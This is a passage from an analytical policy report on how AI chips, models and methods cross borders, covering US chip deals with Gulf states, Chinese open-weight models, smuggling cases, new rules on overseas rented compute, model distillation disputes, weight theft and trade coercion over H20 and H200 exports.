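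It is uncertain whether the programme will cause any transfer that would not have happened anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration must use the programme as economic statecraft, not merely to approve deals that industry would pursue without it. The call for proposals favours markets where American help could decide a buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology. This is a sensible test, but officials will struggle to apply it when selecting proposals, because applicants do not have to name a buyer.

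### Chips for the Gulf

The largest transfers have come through direct agreements with governments in the Middle East. Until 2025 the United States prohibited major sales of AI chips to the Gulf states for fear that they would reach China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The United States then authorised the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 each, far fewer than the parties had discussed. Reuters had reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth of them for G42, an Emirati AI company.

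In July 2026 Washington went much further for the UAE, when a new rule moved the country into an export-control group alongside close American allies, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may now buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, have licence-free status for their data centres in the country. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce promised Qatar permission for up to 300,000 chips in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

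| Country | Date | What Washington agreed to allow | Who may use the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2025 | Up to 35,000 chips | Saudi buyers |
| UAE | 2025 | Up to 35,000 chips | Emirati buyers |
| UAE | July 2026 | Purchases without a licence, until 6 April 2027 for Emirati companies | G42, Core42 and eight American companies |
| Qatar | November 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | QAI, the national AI company (100,000), and American companies (200,000) |

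These are ceilings, not counts of chips delivered. Microsoft gave one of the few delivery figures in November 2025, when it said it had accumulated compute in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100, an older chip, and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The public figures for Saudi Arabia cover only authorisations and plans. The Qatar announcement was too recent for many chips to have been shipped by December 2026.

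The Qatari agreement sets rules for physical security and for who may use the chips remotely. Its "know your customer" rules require data centres to check who is renting their machines. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes these terms as similar to those of its earlier deals in the region and says its export-control bureau will monitor compliance. American companies will run two-thirds of Qatar's chips, which is a further safeguard because Washington can give orders to an American company much more easily than to a foreign state.

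The remaining third could still run hundreds of thousands of copies of a large model. If QAI ran an open-weight model on its chips, no foreign developer could switch the model off.

Money was clearly one motive for these agreements. The Commerce Department valued the Qatari chips at tens of billions of dollars and linked the deal to a May 2025 economic partnership that includes Qatari investment in the United States. The Emirati approval also looks like a reward. It came after the UAE had actively helped the American military campaign in the Middle East, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The UAE had wanted the chips for years, and Washington could use them as a reward because it had previously withheld them.

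The United States keeps some of that leverage through a deadline of 6 April 2027. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by then to retain their status, but the rule does not define what this involves. It might mean a new headquarters, an American parent company or different shareholders. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that this grey area would last as long as the United States saw commercial interest and no evidence of risk. The vagueness is useful to Washington because the companies cannot be sure they have done enough.

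The Gulf states have gained some influence in return. The Emirati fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, no Gulf investor held as much as 5% of it, so these stakes probably bring access to executives more than control over the company.

### China's free models and its larger promises

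China's most important contribution is the open-weight models that Moonshot, DeepSeek and other companies have already released. The companies have commercial reasons to publish them, since a free model can attract foreign developers who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China. Beijing allows the releases and presents them as evidence of its generosity.

In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, contrasts this with Trump's speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, in which Trump called the United States the world leader and rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

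China's proposed institutions are less substantial than the models. At the 2026 New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large developing economies, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. Both were still proposals when The Daily Jagran described them in November. An open-source community would take little to set up, because the models are already public and developers can collaborate online. A cloud platform large enough to matter would need many chips. China is short of chips itself, so sending them to BRICS partners would leave fewer for its own companies.

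Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The organisation would give China a place to discuss rules without American leadership. Membership alone would not provide developing countries with compute, and the original proposal included no budget for it.

Training is easier for China to provide. In September 2024 it promised ten workshops and seminars on AI for developing countries by the end of 2025. These courses can help officials choose and install a model, but they are far too small to create the broad supply of engineers that Ding considers decisive. The free weights therefore account for most of what China has transferred, and recipients could get them without an agreement with Beijing.

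### What a supplier can take back

Washington can refuse the next shipment of chips or let the Emirati exemption expire, and an American company can close a foreign customer's account within minutes. China has no comparable power over weights that it has already allowed its companies to publish. It could stop them from publishing new ones, and existing users would then fall further behind each month. But this would be a clumsy threat in a dispute with one country, because it would affect users everywhere, and a government cannot easily withhold a public download from one country alone.

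Open weights do more to weaken American leverage than to create Chinese leverage. A country that loses access to an American model can switch to a Chinese one, which may be somewhat worse but is good enough for most office work. The UAE has already combined the two countries' technology. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, which they built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Excluding Chinese models from the American export packages does not stop a customer from downloading them later.

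Chips are much harder to replace, so they give Washington the most leverage. The Gulf's plans depend largely on Nvidia, and Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, calls them a huge bet on the company. The risk of this dependence became obvious in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and was reappointed, throwing the company into turmoil. Buying from AMD or Qualcomm would make the Gulf less reliant on Nvidia but not on Washington, because those chips need the same American approvals (EnterpriseAM).

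China may still gain influence more slowly. Engineers who learn on Chinese models may later prefer Chinese cloud services, and the models still avoid certain political subjects when used abroad. But users can retrain a model to remove this restriction, and can switch to a better one when it appears. The American offer is therefore more useful for pressuring a particular government, while the Chinese offer suits a state that wants goodwill in many countries but has no chips to spare for them.

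### Dependence and onward transfer

Many potential recipients fear the leverage that makes sharing attractive to suppliers. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect benefit sharing to reinforce the power of the United States and China, because other countries must choose between them as suppliers and allies. They cite global health, where poorer countries have provided genetic material for research and usually received little of the benefit. In their summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis acknowledge that a leading state may see a recipient's dependence as an advantage. The full report adds that a supplier could break its promise after the recipient had planned around it, leaving the recipient worse off than if there had been no offer.

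Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, is more hopeful. He told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf gains autonomy over time by building itself into America's computing network. He is partly right, because a supplier that has invested billions in a country also loses if the relationship fails. But the dependence is still very unequal, because the United States could find other customers for Nvidia's chips far more easily than the UAE could find other chips.

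Machines kept at home are still vulnerable to attack. Attacks in March 2026 struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its zones there. A state that wants control over its AI also has to defend the buildings or keep copies somewhere safer.

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that large buyers should bargain harder. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so it might be able to demand help with developing its own models as well as access to foreign ones. Few developing countries have a market that large, so the others would probably have to negotiate as a group. Using open-weight models is an easier way to become less dependent on a developer, and offering them is China's best answer to concerns about dependence. Some dependence remains, because users still need chips and will soon want a better model.

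Suppliers have the opposite worry, that a recipient will pass the technology on. The United States relies on the checks in the Gulf agreements and on tighter rules for everyone else. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report, notes that Washington announced the licence requirement for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies on the same day it named the 33 export groups. These rules depend on inspections to work, and chips have reached China through third countries before.

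American officials and companies also argue that if the United States refuses to sell, China will. This is not yet convincing for large orders, because Huawei makes too few chips to have supplied Qatar with the equivalent of 300,000 of Nvidia's latest without leaving its customers at home short. The argument is more convincing for a small country that needs a few thousand chips and would be content with a free Chinese model, and it will become stronger everywhere if Chinese production grows.

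## How much AI capability spreads without its owner's consent?

The United States wrote inspections and customer checks into its Gulf agreements after struggling to control where chips went in Southeast Asia. American developers also accuse Chinese companies of training on their models' answers, and they fear that spies will steal the models themselves. A thief would need to copy a model's weights only once, whereas smugglers have to move thousands of chips to make a difference to a country's compute.

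### Smuggled chips

Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. The cases that researchers can document are small, and the large figures are estimates or accusations.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so the true volume is almost certainly much larger.

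The Financial Times estimated that $1 billion or more of smuggled chips were sold in China in three months of 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals. Nvidia said it had no evidence of any diversion. According to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, a rack of chips cost about $489,000 in China, roughly 50% more than in the United States. That markup would hardly stop a large technology company from buying. If buyers spent the full $1 billion on eight-chip racks at that price, they got about 16,000 chips.

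American prosecutors allege even larger schemes. In March 2026 they charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over the diversion of about $2.5 billion of technology to China, Reuters reports. In October they arrested the owner of a Californian company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Adding these sums to the $3 billion that Juniewicz inferred from Malaysian trade statistics could count some servers twice.

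### Megaspeed

The best-known case, Megaspeed, is still unproven. The company rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and C4ADS estimates that it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

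A blacklisting requires much less proof than a conviction. *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), by the law firm DTL, notes that the two departments' joint statement of November 2026 announced no charges against the company. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Singapore closed an inquiry into it without taking action. Singapore's government has confirmed only that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onward.

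Some evidence suggests that Megaspeed's Nvidia chips were diverted. Nvidia told the American government that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and found the hardware in place. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reports that Bloomberg then compared Nvidia's count with trade records and found that the count had missed 50,000 units sold through other companies. Nvidia replied that it had since inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but would not say how many chips it found there. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* reports that Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found racks with no chips in them. The empty racks do not show where the chips went, and the claim that they went to China comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times.

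American officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S* adds that there is no indication she passed on information of significant value.

Enforcement was slow, perhaps partly because of diplomacy. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary had held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Before Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List for over a year. Leakage therefore depends partly on how much of it a government wants to find, so the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how much occurs.

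### Rented compute

Renting chips abroad posed a different problem because it appeared to be legal for years. The October 2023 controls did not expressly cover it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had advised that providing computing capacity was a service, not an export. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes a 2025 case in which Chinese engineers reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia to train models on American chips and take the models home.

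The Biden administration tried to control the whole trade with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies. The rule also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains. In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. No replacement came for eighteen months, during which data centres multiplied in Singapore and other countries where Chinese companies could rent from them.

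BIS issued the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. A chip's TPP, or total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s, which is also the figure in The Vanguard USA.

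A company running 750 H100s at 40% of their peak performance would need more than fifty years to train a model as large as Grok 4, assuming that training takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The same chips could run several thousand copies of someone else's model. The threshold therefore allows ordinary commercial use but rules out training a frontier model.

BIS also tried to stop customers from splitting their rentals, by counting data centres that share work over a network as one. The control also applies if a non-Chinese customer is known to be training a model for a Chinese company, or if a data centre that bought its chips lawfully later rents more of them to Chinese users than the limit allows. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not make clear whether rentals by separate Chinese customers are added together.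 A company might also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run many copies of a smaller one.

To limit smuggling, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipments.

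The legal basis for the restrictions on renting is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the agency has the authority for everything in the rule. BIS now claims that its 2023 controls already covered some renting, such as when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable. Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

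ChinaTalk estimated that chips rented abroad made up a fifth of China's compute supply, so more compute is at stake than in any documented smuggling case.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation requires only a model's answers, not its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model in breach of its terms of use.

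In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to train on its models' outputs. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

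Outsiders cannot check these figures, because Anthropic did not publish the account data it used to identify the companies. Anthropic also competes with all three and favours strict controls on China. None of the companies immediately answered reporters' questions about Anthropic's claims. China's embassy in Washington called Kratsios's accusation unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. In 2025, when its work on the R1 model appeared in the journal Nature, DeepSeek partly answered earlier accusations. It said R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

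In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested distillation by training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and they improved little on tests of factual knowledge and other tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

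Later work found much larger gains in reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 problems, each with reasoning written by a Google model. Its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when it was made to generate longer reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, so limits on chips would not have prevented it. DeepSeek similarly distilled R1 into another Alibaba model using 800,000 examples. The distilled model scored 73% on the same contest, compared with 80% for R1 itself and 47% for a version trained by trial and error instead.

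These results are compatible, because Alibaba's models already contained a great deal of mathematical knowledge and needed training in how to use it. Distillation seems to help most when a developer already has a strong model of its own. A mathematics contest is also a narrow test. Its problems are short and have definite answers, so a model can do well on it without being able to manage a long project.

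They also help in judging Anthropic's numbers. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 and far too little to supply a model's general knowledge. But MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are sixteen times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, so they could have improved its model considerably at particular tasks. DeepSeek's 150,000 probably mattered much less. Kratsios conceded that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, though they may appear to on selected benchmarks.

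### Stolen weights and methods

Theft of the weights would give a rival the entire model at once. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, examined how developers could prevent this. It defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
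| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

The gap between RAND's top two security levels matters most here, because a frontier model could easily be a top priority for a rival state. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Anthropic repeated that judgment when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Its strongest published claim about its own defences, made in May 2025, was that new protections should stop most attackers outside governments. That claim excluded sophisticated insiders and employees working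 for a state, and covers only part of RAND's third level. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities, but these recommendations don't show what security the company has achieved.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports that theft of weights or training secrets was among the most frequent events in 43 games where players represented governments and AI companies. This shows what players thought a sensible government would do, but real agencies may find theft harder than the players did.

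The best-documented leaks of model weights involved no spies. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it publicly about a week later. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French company's models. Neither model was the strongest available at the time. The November 2026 rule also repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, so the United States formally no longer has a general licensing system for sending them abroad, though such a system would not stop theft.

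Prosecutors have had more success with stolen methods. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software of Google's AI data centres while preparing to start a company in China. His lawyers argued that documents open to thousands of employees were hardly secret. The jury disagreed, but such wide access makes theft difficult to prevent. The conviction does not show that any Chinese developer benefited.

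A South Korean case is closer to the production of AI hardware. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people over the alleged transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. They said one engineer had copied hundreds of production steps by hand and that CXMT had then recruited others from Samsung. If so, CXMT obtained both the instructions and people who had used them, and avoided much of the difficulty that the Soviet bomb designers faced.

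### What atomic spies gained for the Soviet Union

The Soviet bomb is still the best-studied case of a state stealing strategic technology. In 1941 Moscow learned from secret British papers that an atomic bomb was feasible. In March 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote that intelligence had drawn his attention to plutonium and to a method of enriching uranium that Soviet scientists had neglected. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. His younger colleague Theodore Hall had separately passed on information about the same design, so the Soviets could check one source against the other. They tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949.

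Estimates of the time this saved range from very little to about three years. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put it at 18 months or more. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. A Soviet design tested in 1951 gives some support to the earlier date. It was lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful, though its designers had learned from building the copy. More sceptical historians, such as Alex Wellerstein, stress that the supply of uranium and plutonium set the pace. The plutonium for the first bomb was ready only in mid-1949, so an earlier design could not have led to a much earlier test.

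A state that steals training methods may still be held back by a shortage of compute, as the Soviets were by a shortage of plutonium. Stolen weights are ready to use, but they save a close follower only the time it would have needed to catch up. If China's developers trail by six months, stealing the best American model today gives them roughly what they would have built themselves in six months. A country without its own developers would gain much more, though for many purposes it could download an open-weight model instead.

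### When a secret will not keep

The less time a state expects to keep an AI secret, the less it gives up by selling it. Suppose exclusive possession of a model is worth $1 billion a month to a government, and a rival will have an equivalent in six months with or without a sale. Selling the model now gives up about $6 billion of advantage, compared with $60 billion if the secret would last five years. The government should accept any price above that loss, whether the buyer pays in money, minerals or a promise of restraint. If it waits six months, the rival will pay nothing because it will already have an equivalent.

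The calculation assumes that each month of exclusive possession is worth the same, which may not be true when progress is fast. If the monthly value doubles every two months, six months are worth about $20 billion. They could be worth even more if the model greatly speeds up AI research, since its owner might use the head start to build the next model and extend its lead. Even without that effect, six months may give a country enough time to fix the flaws that the model can find in its software before a rival can exploit them. The delay may therefore be most valuable in the same period when the lag is short and selling the secret seems to give up little.

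Leakage is also seldom complete. Smugglers may have moved tens of thousands of chips, but Washington approved sales of nearly 900,000 to Chinese companies in the six months to May 2026, according to licensing figures reported by Reuters. Selling chips because some leak anyway could therefore multiply the number transferred. The argument that leakage justifies selling is stronger for a training method, because a rival may learn all of it from one departing engineer. For model weights, the argument depends on the owner's security, which the owner can still improve, and a government that treats theft as inevitable has less reason to pay for better security.

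## Can trade pressure make a state give up AI technology?

The United States approved sales of nearly 900,000 chips to China during a truce in which China had suspended, but not withdrawn, its limits on exports of minerals that American factories need. It may have approved the sales under pressure, but its officials also gave other reasons, and China then kept most of the chips out.

Economic coercion means threatening a state or its companies with a commercial loss unless they do something they would otherwise refuse. A government can use it to obtain technology by admitting foreign companies to its market only if they hand over know-how, or by threatening to stop selling something the other country cannot quickly replace. The first method puts pressure on companies, which each decide for themselves, while the second puts pressure on their government, because a shortage hurts many industries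 at once and only the government can change its export rules.

### Technology in return for a market

For decades, China has given foreign companies access to its market in exchange for technology. In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues trace the practice in the car industry to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping allowed the industry to seek foreign investment. General Motors sent the first delegation that October. Foreign carmakers later had to form joint ventures with Chinese companies, and from 1994 they could own no more than half of a venture that made cars. China did not lift that limit for passenger cars until 2022.

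In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, published the results of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair foreign practices. The investigators concluded that China used ownership limits, joint-venture requirements and licensing procedures to pressure American companies into transferring technology. They also found that China restricted the terms on which foreigners could license technology to Chinese companies, directed Chinese companies to buy American ones for their technology, and supported theft through hacking. The United States responded with tariffs, at first on $50 billion of Chinese goods a year. China denied forcing the transfers and described them as ordinary commercial contracts.

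Much of the evidence for pressure was testimony, often anonymous, because officials tended to make their requests orally and companies feared retaliation. In a 2017 survey by the US-China Business Council, about a fifth of member companies said they had been asked to transfer technology to China in the previous three years. The requests came more often from Chinese companies than from officials. The state may still bear some responsibility, because a Chinese partner can ask for more when the law requires a foreign company to have one.

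Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, estimated the policy's effect on whole economies. They treated know-how from research as "technology capital", which a company can use in many countries at once. In their model of the world economy, a multinational must give up part of this capital in China to produce there. They used Chinese patent records to choose realistic terms for the deals, and the model fitted actual investment flows much better with the policy than without it. In the model, China gained a great deal from the policy, and the countries that invested there lost.

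These losses can occur even when every company agrees willingly. A carmaker weighs its profits in China against the loss of its own secrets, but has no reason to count the harm to other carmakers that will face a stronger Chinese competitor. Prescott (2015), in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, adds that in the long term, companies invest less in new technology if they expect to give part of it away. But the model overstates all these effects to the extent that barriers other than the policy kept investment between China and richer countries low.

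Bai and colleagues tested whether knowledge passed from foreign carmakers to their Chinese partners, using the quality of cars sold in China between 2001 and 2014. They compared different aspects of quality within the same car, because foreign companies may have picked the better Chinese carmakers as partners, which would make a simple comparison of carmakers with and without foreign partners misleading. If a foreign company makes good engines and poor brakes, and its knowledge passes to its Chinese partner, the cars the partner sells under its own brand should also have better engines than brakes. Bai and colleagues found this pattern, and further tests suggested that the knowledge passed through workers who changed employers and through suppliers that served both companies.

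Ownership ties had a modest effect, accounting for 8.3% of the improvement in the partners' own models, relative to models from Chinese companies without such ties. In a 2023 draft with somewhat different estimates, Bai and colleagues put the gain in sales at 0.9 to 3.9%, compared with what unrestricted foreign investment would have produced. The 8.3% excludes anything that Chinese carmakers without foreign partners also learned, so it does not contradict the large national gains in the work by Holmes and colleagues. But the modest effect suggests that China could have learned much of what it did without requiring joint ventures.

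A similar condition would put little pressure on the companies that build the best AI models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Nvidia has more to lose. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). But Nvidia could not regain access to that market by handing over designs, because the American government decides what it may sell. The Chinese market instead gave Nvidia a reason to lobby Washington.

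### The threat to withhold minerals

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. It also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*.

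A government has reason to give in to a threat if it expects to lose more by refusing than by conceding. Suppose losing its supply of a mineral would cost a country $100 billion before it found new suppliers, and its leaders see a 30% chance that the other side will carry out the threat. The expected loss is $30 billion, so they should concede anything they value at less than that. This might include an older chip but not the weights of a frontier model. The threat weakens as the threatened country stockpiles the mineral and opens its own mines, so the other side has reason to use it early.

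China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it introduced export controls on some rare earths. The resulting shortage of rare-earth magnets stopped production at a Ford plant in Chicago for a week in May.

Also in April, Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* puts the H100 at 3.3 to 6.7 times the speed of the H20, but the H20 still outperformed most AI chips that China could make in volume. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), officials told Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that exporting it would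 require a licence indefinitely.

The restriction lasted three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to license the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the trade deal on magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a negotiating chip, although a month earlier he had told senators that the government was not exchanging chips for rare earths. In late May Washington had also restricted chip-design software, and it lifted that restriction in early July once China had agreed to resume rare-earth shipments.

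A second confrontation followed in the autumn. At the end of September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. In October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened new tariffs of 100%. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the wider controls and the United States suspended the ownership rule, both for a year.

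### The H200 decision and its conditions

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, AFP reported, and the decision did not cover the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. According to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), Trump said the government would collect a 25% fee, and that the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips.

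BIS (2026) turned the decision into a rule on 15 January. Until then, it had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which it can read stored data) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both fall within these limits.

Mondaq lists the requirements for exporters. The computing power an exporter sends to China and Macau must be less than half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. It must certify that the United States has enough of the chips, that American buyers will face no delay and that the exports will not take up factory capacity those buyers need. An American laboratory must test the chips. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on who may use the chips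 remotely. The rule bars any sale involving a military end user, according to a description quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

The United States imposed the fee as a 25% import tariff. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing, so the government can tax them on the way in.

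The conditions on supply are easier to enforce than those on use, because American companies keep their sales records in the United States, while American inspectors need Beijing's permission to enter a Chinese data centre. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that witnesses told Congress it would be almost impossible to keep privately bought chips from helping China's armed forces.

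### Approved, exported and delivered

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures in November 2026. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them. Nearly a third were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes Chris McGuire, a former American official, who questioned whether the department had carried out a serious security review.

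Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the same committee on 14 July that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. His statement and the figures above can both be true, because a licence only permits a sale. The customer must still place an order, Nvidia must have the chips and China must let them in. Mathur notes that the disclosures marked several large orders as approved but "not shipped". Some approvals may also overlap. ByteDance's companies had permission to buy about 75,000 chips from Nvidia and a similar number from AMD, and they may not have wanted both.

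| Stage | Amount | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sought permission | 3.4 million chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Washington approved | 879,868 chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Exports, according to Kessler | "Minimal" | Up to 14 July 2026 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China | $2.4 billion | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 chips | Early November 2026 |
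| Reached several large companies | About 10,000 chips each | The months before November 2026 |

The Hong Kong figure comes from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. It is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If an H200 sells for about $27,000, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 90,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost around $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of the stored chips as sold, some may have come through intermediaries, or the sources may have been wrong.

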